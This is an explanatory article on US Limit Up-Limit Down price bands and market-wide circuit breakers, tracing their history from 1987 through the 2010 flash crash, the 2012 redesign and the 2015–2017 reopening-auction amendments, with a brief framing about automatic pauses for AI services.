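# Limit Up-Limit Down price bands and the 2012 redesign of US market-wide circuit breakers, with their lessons for automatic pauses of AI services

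## How US markets halted trading before 2012

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops stock trading once prices have moved by a set amount. The United States has two kinds. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) applies to single stocks and keeps trades within a price band, a lowest and a highest permitted price that follow the stock's recent average. The market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below its previous close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, approved both on 31 May 2012.

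Limit Up-Limit Down price bands and market-wide circuit breakers both act on a measured signal under a rule written in advance, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a crash whether to stop. Companies considering automatic pauses for their AI services similarly have to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. The 2012 stock market rules are useful here partly because they were a second attempt. The older rules stopped trading in 1997 when there was no need to, and did not stop it in 2010 when some stocks briefly traded for a penny.

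### Many venues, one set of prices

A company lists its shares on one exchange, its primary listing exchange, but investors can trade them in many other places. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1 percent of the trading in its listed stocks in 2005 but only 25.1 percent in 2009, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The rest went to rival exchanges, to more than 200 brokers who filled orders in-house, and to about 32 "dark pools", private venues that do not publish their quotes.

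A common feed of prices links these venues. Each exchange sends its quotes and trades to one of two data processors, which combine them and publish the best bid (the highest price any buyer is quoting on any exchange) and the best offer (the lowest price any seller is quoting). With some exceptions, an SEC rule adopted in 2005 bars a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying and will honour immediately.

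The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, write their own trading rules and file them with the SEC. When a rule has to work identically everywhere, they can file a joint plan, as they did for LULD. A halt needs that kind of coordination because if one exchange stops trading while the others continue, orders can go to the others.

### From the 1987 crash to the 1998 thresholds

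On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Heavy trading overwhelmed the exchanges' systems and delayed reports of quotes and trades. By the middle of the next day, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that exchanges were halting trading in one stock after another, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with anyone. Rumours spread that clearing houses, the bodies that settle trades between firms, were in financial trouble. The markets came close to shutting down before prices recovered that afternoon.

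A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady, then chairman of the investment firm Dillon Read, recommended circuit breakers in January 1988. Markets had in effect halted anyway, and the task force thought planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Its argument did not depend on halts holding prices up. In May, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, proposed the thresholds and halt lengths, which the exchanges adopted in October. Trading in stocks, options and index futures would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400.

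Those figures came to roughly 12 and 20 percent of the Dow at the time. The Working Group had expected quarterly reviews to keep them near those percentages, but nobody changed them for more than eight years, during which the Dow more than doubled. By July 1996 the first halt, which was meant for a historic crash, would have been triggered by a fall of only 4.5 percent, and the second by a fall of 7 percent. That month the two regulators cut the length of the halts by half and pressed the exchanges to raise the triggers. Early in 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points. The SEC accepted this as an improvement but still considered the levels too low.

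The Dow triggered the market-wide circuit breakers on 27 October 1997. At 1:59 p.m. it was within seven points of the first trigger, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the trigger at 2:36 p.m., down 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., the Dow dropped another 200 points and hit the second trigger at 3:30 p.m. The second halt was set to last an hour, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early, with the Dow down 7.18 percent. The next morning the Dow fell a further 2.6 percent, then recovered and finished the day up 4.7 percent.

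After the Senate's securities subcommittee asked what had happened, staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. The Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Brokers had not run short of cash, order systems had no backlog, and most traders spent the half hour waiting. Half of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE reopened within two minutes of the halt's end. On the ordinary morning of 23 October, which the staff used for comparison, half had opened within six minutes.

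The second halt worried the staff more. S&P 500 stocks had fallen at about 0.01 percent a minute during the morning, 0.03 percent a minute approaching the first halt, and 0.10 percent a minute between the reopening and the second halt. The gap between buyers' and sellers' quotes was about 50 percent wider than on the comparison day. This fits what traders call the magnet effect, in which people who expect a halt rush to sell before it arrives, and sellers had reason to think the next halt would close the market until morning. The staff did not treat the effect as proven, because they had only one event, on a very volatile day, and the fall had slowed a little just before 3:30 p.m. Still, a one-hour halt that begins at 3:30 p.m. is an early close, and an early close on a day when many options expire could leave firms with positions they cannot hedge.

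In April 1998 the regulators approved a new set of halts at 10, 20 and 30 percent. The NYSE converted the percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close over the previous month, so the triggers could no longer drift far. The length of the halt now depended on the time of day:

| Fall in the Dow | Before 1:00 p.m. | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | From 2:30 p.m. |
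|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | no halt |
| 20 percent | 2 hours | 1 hour | rest of the day | rest of the day |
| 30 percent | rest of the day | rest of the day | rest of the day | rest of the day |

The revision addressed nearly all of the 1997 complaints. However, it left a wide range of market declines that would not trigger a halt, and it still relied on a single index.

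### 6 May 2010

Shares were already falling on 6 May 2010 on worries about Greek government debt when the decline suddenly accelerated shortly after 2:30 p.m. Within minutes the broad indexes fell more than five percent further, then recovered almost as fast. The drop did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers, which had halted trading only once since 1988, according to *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* by the law firm Kelley Drye.

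The crash did not trigger a halt because the Dow fell less than 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m. At that hour, the Dow had to fall 20 percent to trigger a halt, and the market would then have closed for the day.

One automatic pause did take effect that afternoon, in the futures market. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, trades on the Chicago exchange CME. CME's software pauses a contract if the next trades would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level). It paused the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price then rebounded. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but buyers might have arrived anyway, and one episode is not enough to tell whether the pause caused the rebound.

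No comparable safeguard covered individual stocks on every venue, and the damage among them was very uneven. About 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 p.m. price, but the other 14 percent fell further, some to one cent. The trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares traded at $100,000.

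A penny price was possible because many exchanges required market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell, to quote a price on each side at all times but generally did not dictate what the price should be. A firm that wanted to stop buying could therefore offer one cent. Traders called this a stub quote, and nobody expected it to matter because there would always be better bids. On 6 May the better bids disappeared, and market orders, which sell at whatever price is available, were filled at stub quotes. Stop-loss orders added to the selling because many of them turn into market orders when the price falls to a set level. Exchange-traded funds, which trade like stocks and usually follow an index, made up about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled the worst of these trades after the close.

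CFTC and SEC staff also examined the effects of exchanges acting separately. The NYSE could pause automatic trading in a fast-moving stock, and during a pause brokers could send their orders to other venues with fewer buyers. Some market participants said the pauses deepened the fall in certain stocks, while others thought they gave buyers time to return. In the minutes before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the listing exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, as the rules allowed when another exchange was slow to respond. The staff treated the effects of both practices as hypotheses. Either way, the events of that afternoon were a good reason to adopt a circuit breaker for each stock that applied on all venues at once.

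### The single-stock pilot and its defect

The exchanges and FINRA introduced a single-stock circuit breaker pilot within weeks. If a stock's price rose or fell 10 percent or more within five minutes, its primary listing exchange paused trading for five minutes, and every other venue had to stop trading it too.

The SEC's order in the Federal Register (2012) describes how the pilot expanded in three stages. It began in June 2010 with the stocks of the S&P 500. In September 2010 it added the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, and selected exchange-traded products, a category that includes exchange-traded funds. The third stage, in June 2011, added nearly all other listed stocks, with looser triggers of 30 percent for those priced at a dollar or more and 50 percent for those below. The SEC addressed stub quotes separately in November 2010, when it approved rules requiring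 market makers to quote within a set percentage of the prevailing price.

The pilot's weakness was that it paused a stock only after a trade had already happened at an extreme price. For example, a broker might mistype an order for a stock trading steadily at $50 and sell far more shares than intended. The order would use up the bids near $50, and the last shares would sell at $38. The listing exchange would pause the stock because of the 24 percent fall, but the seller would already have sold at $38. Everyone else would have to wait five minutes while the exchange considered whether to cancel the sale, even though their view of the company had not changed. The pilot's trigger did not distinguish such a mistake from a real collapse in the company's value.

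A price band reverses the sequence by blocking trades outside the limit before any pause. With a limit five percent below $50, the part of the order that would have sold under $47.50 cannot trade. Trading pauses only if the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, which is better evidence that traders want a different price. The SEC described the bands as the defence against errors and momentary gaps in buying or selling, and the pauses as a way to accommodate "more fundamental price moves".

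Later evidence mostly supports the change. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites the exchanges' finding that they had cancelled fewer trades since the bands came in. SEC economists also found evidence that extreme, short-lived volatility was lower than under the pilot, although the result depended on the method.

### The approvals of 31 May 2012

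The exchanges and FINRA filed the LULD Plan on 5 April 2011. Eighteen comment letters followed, most of them supporting the idea. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, called it an improvement on the pilot. CME Group, the futures exchange company, shared the goal but considered the design too complicated and too poorly coordinated. It warned that the Plan could undermine trading during a market-wide shortage of buyers. The SEC put off its decision three times, and the exchanges amended the Plan a week before the final deadline.

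On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan as a one-year pilot. It also approved changes to the market-wide halts, lowering the thresholds to 7, 13 and 20 percent and replacing the Dow with the S&P 500. Both were due to start on 4 February 2013 but took effect on 8 April 2013. The Plan remained a pilot until the SEC made it permanent on 11 April 2019.

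## How the price bands are calculated

One of the two data processors calculates each stock's price bands from a reference price, which follows its recent trade prices, and a percentage that depends on the kind of stock. The processor publishes the bands to all venues between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m.

### The reference price

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reproduces the text of the Plan, which defines the reference price as the arithmetic mean price of all eligible trades in the stock over the previous five minutes. Eligible trades are, broadly, those that can update the stock's published last sale price. The mean is not weighted by trade size, so a sale of 100 shares counts as much as a sale of 10,000. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference price stays in force.

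The processor recalculates the mean continuously but rarely changes the bands. It adopts a new reference price only when the new mean differs from the current reference price by at least 1 percent and that reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds. Without these two conditions, the bands would shift with almost every trade, and brokers would have trouble knowing which prices were allowed.

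Because there are no earlier trades to average at the start of the day, the first reference price is normally the stock's opening price on its primary listing exchange. For the next five minutes, the processor averages that price and the trades since.

### The percentages

To get the bands, the processor takes a percentage of the reference price and adds it to, or subtracts it from, that price:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage), rounded to the nearest cent

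The percentage depends on the stock's tier and price. Tier 1 contains stocks in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (ETPs). Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous day's close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Last 25 minutes of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5 percent | 10 percent | Tier 1 doubles to 10 percent; Tier 2 stays at 10 |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20 percent | 20 percent | both double to 40 percent |
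| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | both double |

Very low-priced stocks need a separate rule because a move of a cent or two is a large percentage of their price. The two limits in the bottom row are equal at a price of 20 cents, so a stock at 10 cents has a band of 7.5 cents either side, while a stock at 50 cents has a band of 15 cents, or 30 percent. At 74 cents, the 15-cent limit is about 20 percent, which nearly matches the band in the row above.

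At $3.00, by contrast, the band width jumps. A Tier 1 stock that closed at $3.05 can move about 15 cents from its reference price the next day, while one that closed at $2.95 can move 59 cents. The previous close also determines which row applies for the whole day. A Tier 1 stock that closes at $3.20 and drops to $2.50 the next morning keeps its 5 percent band until 3:35 p.m. and cannot get the 20 percent band until the following day.

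Leveraged ETPs aim to return a multiple of the daily move in an index or other asset, so a fund with a leverage ratio of three should fall about 6 percent when its index falls 2 percent. The Plan puts all leveraged ETPs in Tier 2, however heavily they trade, and multiplies the Tier 2 percentage by the leverage ratio. A triple-leveraged fund priced above $3.00 therefore has bands 30 percent above and below its reference price.

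### A worked example, and a slow fall

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $40.00 can trade within 5 percent of that price, between $38.00 and $42.00. If the five-minute mean falls to $39.70, the bands don't change, because the mean is only 0.75 percent below the reference price. If a few more low trades then pull the mean to $39.40, which is 1.5 percent below, and the 30 seconds have passed, the processor adopts $39.40 as the reference price. The new bands, 5 percent either side of it, are $37.43 and $41.37.

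The lower band has moved down by 57 cents, although the stock never touched it. If the decline continues slowly enough, the band can keep moving down all day without being touched. The next table shows the same stock losing 10 cents a minute for an hour, with trades evenly spaced.

| Minutes since the fall began | Stock price | Reference price | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $38.00 |
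| 20 | $38.00 | $38.42 | $36.50 |
| 40 | $36.00 | $36.54 | $34.71 |
| 60 | $34.00 | $34.40 | $32.68 |

After 20 minutes the stock is at $38.00, where the lower band started, but the band has since fallen to $36.50. After an hour the stock has lost 15 percent and is still well above the band. If it had instead fallen $2.00 in 40 seconds, the five-minute mean would have moved by only about 13 cents, so the reference price would have stayed at $40.00 and no trades could have taken place below $38.00.

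In a smooth decline, a Tier 1 stock priced above $3.00 reaches its lower band only if it keeps falling by about 1.6 percent a minute or more. This is because the five-minute mean is about equal to the price two and a half minutes earlier, and the reference price can lag behind the mean by up to another 1 percent. A stock falling steadily by 1 percent a minute would lose about 45 percent of its value in an hour without reaching the band. Real prices move less smoothly, so some slower declines would reach the band through a sudden drop.

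The SEC wants the bands to control the speed of price moves. Its 2024 order in the Federal Register describes them as a curb on extraordinary volatility, for example "the velocity of significant price moves". That suits a crash like the one of 6 May 2010, and it suits a mistyped order. When a stock falls over several hours, buyers have time to look at the company and decide whether the stock has become cheap. A band measured from the previous close would also catch the slow fall, but it would block trades when a company had really lost a third of its value.

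The drawback is that the bands allow a slow fall whether or not it is justified. The market-wide circuit breakers measure the day's total loss, but only for the S&P 500. If a single stock falls gradually, no automatic mechanism stops it, although its listing exchange can still decide to halt trading in it.

### Why the tiers have different widths

A price band should be narrow enough to prevent trades at prices far from what the stock is worth, but wide enough that ordinary movement doesn't set off trading pauses, which make it harder for buyers and sellers to find a price. The right width therefore depends on how much the stock normally moves. Shares of large, heavily traded companies normally move less over a few minutes than those of small ones.

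Figures for 2021 support the distinction between tiers for ordinary stocks. They come from *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023), which the NYSE's general counsel filed for the exchanges and FINRA. The filing counts limit states, the periods of up to 15 seconds in which the best quote is at the edge of the band. Among stocks priced above $3.00, excluding ETPs, Tier 1 had about 18 limit states a day across 1,023 stocks, and Tier 2 had about 284 across 5,919. That is 1.8 a day per 100 stocks in Tier 1 and 4.8 in Tier 2, even though the Tier 2 bands were twice as wide for most of the day. With 5 percent bands, Tier 2 stocks would presumably have reached the edge far more often.

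The case for sorting ETPs in the same way was always weaker. An unleveraged ETP belongs in Tier 1 if its trading averages more than $2 million a day, and the exchanges update the list every six months. As Jarkowski explains, the $2 million figure came from the hurried single-stock pilot of 2010. Nobody had time then to study whether lightly traded funds needed wider bands, and nobody did so when the Plan adopted the figure in 2012. The cut-off also has an odd effect on new funds. They all start in Tier 2, but many trade heavily for a day or two just after launch, which can put them in Tier 1 for six months before they drop back.

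### What changed when the Plan became permanent

Until 2019 the bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, on the reasoning that prices move most just after the open. The Eighteenth Amendment, which made the Plan permanent, ended this doubling, as well as the doubling in the last 25 minutes for Tier 2 stocks above $3.00.

When the opening period ended at 9:45 a.m., the bands shrank to half their width, the only time in the day they narrowed, and traders who had not yet moved their quotes could find them outside the new limits. According to a letter from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, more than 21 percent of all limit states and trading pauses came in the next five minutes, a little over 1 percent of the trading day. The exchanges also showed that a disproportionate number of erroneous trades happened while the bands were wide.

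However, the exchanges projected from past trading that narrower bands at the open would cause more interruptions. They estimated that the number of stocks entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes would rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, and the number of ETPs from 0.5 to 1.4. They argued that the actual increase would be smaller because traders would learn to quote inside the new bands. The SEC accepted this tradeoff. It said that nobody could practically have tested the prediction about traders' behaviour in advance, and it asked the exchanges to report on it afterwards.

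In the last 25 minutes before the close, a Tier 2 stock could trade up to 20 percent above or below its reference price, so its price could in principle swing by 40 percent without leaving the band. Yet very few trades happened outside the ordinary 10 percent limits, and there were nearly ten times fewer trading pauses than in any other 25-minute stretch of the day. The exchanges estimated that halving the bands would roughly triple the pauses in this period but still leave it with the fewest of any in the day. Some people in the industry also wanted to stop exchanges from cancelling clearly erroneous trades while the bands were in force. The bands would then be the only safeguard against such trades, and a 20 percent limit would let many of them stand.

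The SEC made the whole Plan permanent based on the findings about cancelled trades and short-lived volatility, and on separate analyses by the exchanges and its own economists showing that more than 90 percent of limit states ended within five seconds. One study by SEC economists instead found more trading pauses and more cancelled trades in Tier 2 than under the single-stock pilot. The SEC replied that the study covered a period when the processors were using faulty reference prices for stocks that opened without a trade, and that pauses had fallen since a 2016 amendment fixed the problem. This explanation is reasonable, but the order does not report a rerun of the study on later data.

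Since the LULD plan became permanent, the exchanges and FINRA have had to publish statistics every quarter and an assessment every year, including whether the percentages still suit the stocks they cover. The LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* compares limit states and pauses in 2025 with those in 2024 by time of day, tier and volatility. The exchanges addressed the 2019 prediction in their 2023 filing, saying that traders had adjusted to the narrower bands without a large increase in pauses, but they gave no figures there to support this.

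### The failed attempt to move more funds into Tier 1

ETP issuers had been asking for narrower bands on their smaller funds. They worried that a large order could push a thinly traded fund 8 or 9 percent away from the value of its assets, which a 10 percent band would allow. In October 2023 the exchanges and FINRA responded with the Twenty-Third Amendment. It would have put every ETP in Tier 1 except single-stock ETPs, which would have taken the tier of the stock they follow. Leveraged funds would have kept their multiplier, so the bands on most threefold funds would have narrowed from 30 percent to 15 percent.

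Jarkowski describes a study of trading from late 2019 to mid-2021, which included the crash at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exchanges first compared how much quotes moved from one second to the next. Tier 2 funds without leverage moved slightly less on average than ordinary Tier 1 stocks, which already had the narrower bands. Together, about 1,500 of these funds entered a limit state about 4.5 times a day in 2021, compared with 18 times for about 1,000 Tier 1 stocks.

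Next the exchanges calculated where Tier 1 bands would have been for the Tier 2 funds and found 101,956 trades that had taken place between those narrower bands and the actual ones. The narrower bands would have stopped $711.1 million of trading if they had prevented all of these trades. If all the trades had instead gone ahead at the edge of the narrower band, the exchanges estimated the amount affected at $36.8 million. Ten days accounted for 61 percent of the higher total. On a typical day the change would have affected nine funds.

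The hypothetical narrower band would have helped a seller if the fund's price fell through it and soon recovered, because the seller had got a poor price. If the price kept falling, the band would only have delayed the sale and led to a worse price. The exchanges reported that five minutes after the trades, prices had moved back from the trade price for about 70 percent of the trades and 74 percent of the shares.

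The SEC rejected the amendment on 16 September 2024. Its order in the Federal Register found a flaw in that last calculation. The exchanges had compared the trade price with the midpoint of the quotes five minutes later. Suppose buyers are bidding $9 and sellers are asking $11, and someone sells at $9. If the quotes don't change, the midpoint five minutes later is still $10, and the method records a $1 recovery. When the exchanges compared midpoint with midpoint instead, one of their figures fell from 74 percent to 52 percent. The SEC called 52 percent little better than chance, because prices over a few minutes go up about as often as down.

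The exchanges' other corrected figures were better. More than 60 percent of trades still reversed after five and ten minutes, as did more than 60 percent of shares after ten minutes. The SEC noted that small trades seemed more likely to reverse than large ones, so it is unclear how much money a narrower band would have protected.

A more damaging objection was that the exchanges' data mostly described 20 large leveraged funds, while the amendment would have changed the rules for about 2,000 small ones. The exchanges had pooled every trade in more than 2,000 Tier 2 funds. Tier 2 includes leveraged funds of any size, and three of them each traded over $1 billion a day in the second half of 2023. The SEC calculated that the 20 busiest funds made up 76 percent of the pooled trades, so an average across those trades mostly reflects these funds. The exchanges also analyzed 65 commodity funds separately,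 but that still left out nearly all the others.

The comparison of volatility had a similar weakness, because a fund can look calm when its quotes are merely infrequent. The typical unleveraged Tier 2 fund gets about 2,900 quote updates a day, so in at least 20,500 of the 23,400 seconds in a trading day the measured change is zero because there was no new quote. The SEC added that more news builds up between trades when a fund seldom trades, so a 6 percent jump between trades may be a fair response to that news, and a 5 percent band would interrupt it.

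None of this proves that narrower bands would harm small funds, but the exchanges had to show that the change was in the public interest, and the SEC decided that pooled averages could not show this. The SEC was more lenient in 2019, when it accepted narrower bands at the open despite a projection that limit states would quadruple for stocks. That time, the exchanges had pointed to erroneous trades at a particular time of day, and their case did not depend on an average across very different funds. A new proposal would probably need evidence broken down by type of fund and by how often each fund trades.

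The $2 million cut-off therefore remains. The LULD Plan's website still has a list of Tier 1 funds, dated 1 January 2026, and lightly traded funds not on it keep their 10 percent bands.

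## From price band to trading pause and reopening

When a stock is worth less than its lower band, trades within the band cannot reach the new price. LULD therefore has a second step, a trading pause of at least five minutes on every venue, which ends with an auction.

### Fifteen seconds at the edge of the band

The Plan's current text, which the SEC published in June 2026, sets out the sequence. The Tier 1 stock in the earlier example has a reference price of $40.00 and bands at $38.00 and $42.00. At 11:00:00 a large sell order arrives and uses up bids until the highest one left is $37.95. No venue may fill the rest of the order at that price. The processor still publishes the $37.95 bid but flags it as non-executable.

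Sellers cannot go below $38.00 either, because venues cannot display offers below the lower band. At 11:00:02 a seller offers 2,000 shares at $38.00. The best offer now equals the lower band, which puts the stock in a limit state. The processor flags the offer and stops updating the reference price and the bands. A limit state also begins when the best bid rises to the upper band.

Suppose that at 11:00:05 other traders buy all 2,000 shares. The limit state ends, and the processor immediately calculates new bands from the mean price of the last five minutes, including trades made during the limit state. If that mean is $39.60, the stock can now trade between $37.62 and $41.58. The limit state would also end if the seller cancelled the offer. But if any of the shares offered at $38.00 remain after 15 seconds, at 11:00:17, the primary listing exchange declares a trading pause. Venues may keep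 displaying bids and offers during the pause, but nobody can trade.

After a mistyped order, somebody is likely to take the bargain at $38.00 within the 15 seconds. But if the company has just announced that its main drug has failed, buyers may think the stock is worth $26, and nobody will pay $38.00. Waiting longer would not help, because the band is frozen during the limit state and the price cannot fall to what buyers would pay. The pause lets the exchange look for a new price in an auction, which the Plan exempts from the bands.

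The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 trading pauses in 2025, or about one pause for every nine limit states. Some limit states that ended without a pause may still have been part of a real decline, in which sellers withdrew their offers and the stock went on falling within its new, lower band. But a rule that paused a stock the moment it touched the band would have caused about nine times as many interruptions.

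In 2016, an SEC advisory committee recommended that a stock in a limit state keep trading within its bands instead of pausing. The stock would stay open to anyone willing to trade at the permitted prices, but after bad news there may be no buyers at those prices until the bands have moved a long way down. The Plan still requires the pause.

### The straddle state

For a moment after the large order in the example, the best bid was $37.95, below the lower band, while the best offer was still inside the band at, say, $38.40. The stock was then in a straddle state, which occurs when the best bid is below the lower band or the best offer is above the upper band, and the stock is not in a limit state. A buyer could still accept the $38.40 offer, but a seller had no bid inside the band to sell to.

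A straddle state has no time limit and does not automatically lead to a pause. The primary listing exchange may declare one if trading "deviates from normal trading characteristics" and a pause would serve the Plan's purpose. Each exchange writes its own policy for this decision. Some discretion makes sense, because a wide gap between bid and offer may mean that buyers have withdrawn, or only that few people are interested in the stock that day. But similar stocks listed on different exchanges may get different treatment.

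The LULD Operating Committee counted 1,038,459 straddle states in 2025 and considers them much less significant than limit states. It attributes them mainly to wide quotes at the start of the day, which narrow as trading gets going. Straddle states are more frequent then, but only a third of the 2025 total came in the first 15 minutes, and 59 percent came between 9:45 a.m. and the last 25 minutes of trading.

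In its 2019 order, the SEC cites an analysis by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research that found more than 140 straddle states a day lasting over five minutes. They were more likely in small, volatile and thinly traded stocks, and on days when the stock had no opening trade. In 2016 the exchanges proposed dropping the straddle state from the Plan, but they then asked the SEC to keep it while they studied alternatives, and it is still in the Plan.

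### The reopening auction

Five minutes after declaring a pause, the primary listing exchange tries to reopen the stock. It looks for a single price at which to match the buy and sell orders it has collected, and all the matched orders trade at that price. This price indicates the stock's value better than the first few trades after a halt would, because it draws on everyone who has sent an order.

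The exchange also sets limits on the auction price, known as collars. If the price would fall outside the collars, or if market orders would go unfilled within them, the exchange extends the pause for another five minutes. With each extension, it widens the collar on the side under pressure, a method that all the primary listing exchanges agreed on and the SEC published. When sellers outnumber buyers, the exchange moves the lower collar down, and moves it down again if the imbalance remains after another five minutes.

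After the drug announcement, the auction might need several extensions to reach $26.00. Trading would then resume with $26.00 as the new reference price and bands at $24.70 and $27.30. During the pause, the processor publishes the auction's reference price, its collars and the number of extensions, so traders on other venues can follow the auction.

If a stock is paused during the last ten minutes of trading, its primary listing exchange tries to hold the usual closing auction instead of reopening the stock first. This avoids a reopening auction followed almost immediately by a closing one. Since a pause lasts at least five minutes, any stock that pauses after 3:45 p.m. on a normal day stays paused until the close. Other venues can trade it again after the closing auction, or from 4:05 p.m. if there is none.

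### 24 August 2015

Most of these reopening rules came after 24 August 2015, when hundreds of funds paused, reopened and paused again. Asian stock markets had fallen sharply overnight. According to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), S&P 500 futures dropped to their own 5 percent limit before the US stock market opened.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the staff's summary of what followed. SPY, the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500, opened at 9:30 a.m. down 5.2 percent from Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. Just after the open, trading in ETPs was at least five times the normal volume in nearly every size group, while the number of shares quoted near the best price was down by more than 90 percent, so heavy selling met very few buyers.

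An ETP's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because a trader can buy the fund when it trades below that value, sell the stocks it holds, and keep the difference. That was hard to do on 24 August. The NYSE opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares) also took effect in more than 2,000 securities that day, making it harder for traders to sell stocks they did not already own.

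But late openings cannot be the whole explanation. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on time.

The same article gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 ETPs, an average of more than three each. The other 220 were in ordinary stocks and other securities. Yet 80 percent of ETPs did not pause.

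Economists at the SEC compared 1,569 exchange-traded funds, 302 of which had paused that morning, to find out what set the paused funds apart. A fund's size, usual trading volume, volatility and usual number of waiting orders did not predict whether it would pause. A model based on volume spikes, drops in liquidity, turnover and correlation with the S&P 500 correctly sorted 20 very similar US stock funds into those that paused and those that did not. But 20 funds are few for a model with four variables, and a spike in volume or a drop in liquidity may only show up once the trouble has started.

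The pauses could not do much good if the funds reopened at the wrong price. NYSE Arca, which listed most of the funds, limited price moves in reopening auctions to 1, 2 or 5 percent, depending on the security's price. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $43 a share, but panicked sellers had pushed the fund down to $30. With a 2 percent limit, it could reopen no higher than $30.60. A 5 percent band would then stop it at $32.13, and if buying continued, it would pause again. If every auction raised the price by 2 percent and every band allowed another 5, the fund would need five more pauses, and at least 25 minutes, to get back to $43. Anyone who sold in the meantime would have received less than the holdings were worth.

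*ETFs* (2016), by the fund company WisdomTree, describes this pattern, in which securities paused when their prices fell and again when they recovered. The bands hindered the recovery when they narrowed from double to normal width at 9:45 a.m., while many prices were still rising. A group of fund managers, banks and trading firms later complained about this in a letter to the SEC.

The rules also let other venues start trading ten minutes after the pause began if the primary listing exchange had not yet reopened the stock. This was meant to keep one slow exchange from delaying trading everywhere else, but it also meant that buyers and sellers could spread across venues just when the auction depended on having them in one place.

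Accounts at the time emphasized different faults. One critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought five minutes was "not enough time for the underlying markets to find a point of stability". ICI, the fund industry's trade group, pointed to the exchanges' lack of common reopening rules. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the SEC partly blamed NYSE Arca's rules and also blamed the market orders that added to the selling. These explanations are compatible, because the auctions needed both enough time for buyers to arrive and room to move the price by more than 2 percent.

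Among the 41 largest companies, six fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after their opening auctions, but only one of the six paused. The bands probably explain part of this. They start from the opening price, so a stock that opened 12 percent down could fall almost another 10 percent and stay inside the double-width band.

### Waiting for the primary listing exchange

NYSE Arca made the first changes. It told the SEC that its auction limits had been too narrow (Federal Register, 2015), and in December 2015 it announced plans to widen them to 3, 5 and 10 percent. With those limits, the fund in the example above could have reopened at $31.50 instead of $30.60, still far below $43. Any fixed limit will be too narrow on some days, and a very wide one offers little protection on ordinary days. Starting with a narrow limit and widening it at each extension avoids having to choose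 one number for both kinds of day.

The exchanges and FINRA filed the Twelfth Amendment to the Plan in September 2016, and the SEC approved it on 19 January 2017. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) explains that the amendment removed the ten-minute allowance, so every venue now has to wait until the primary listing exchange has reopened the stock. The amendment also prevents trading from resuming after a pause without price bands, which was previously possible in some circumstances.

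Making every venue wait for one exchange means a computer failure there could keep a stock paused everywhere. The amendment therefore lets other venues resume trading if the primary listing exchange reports that a technical problem prevents it from reopening the stock. They must wait at least ten minutes from the start of the pause, and the price bands are three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds of trading.

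Since 2013, a stock that paused in the last ten minutes of trading had stayed paused until the closing auction. With extensions, a pause that began earlier could now run into those ten minutes, so the amendment applied the rule to those pauses too.

The next amendment, which the SEC approved in April 2017, added the requirement to publish the auction's price limits and extensions, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Thirteenth Amendment*. The primary listing exchanges introduced the new auctions on 20 November 2017.

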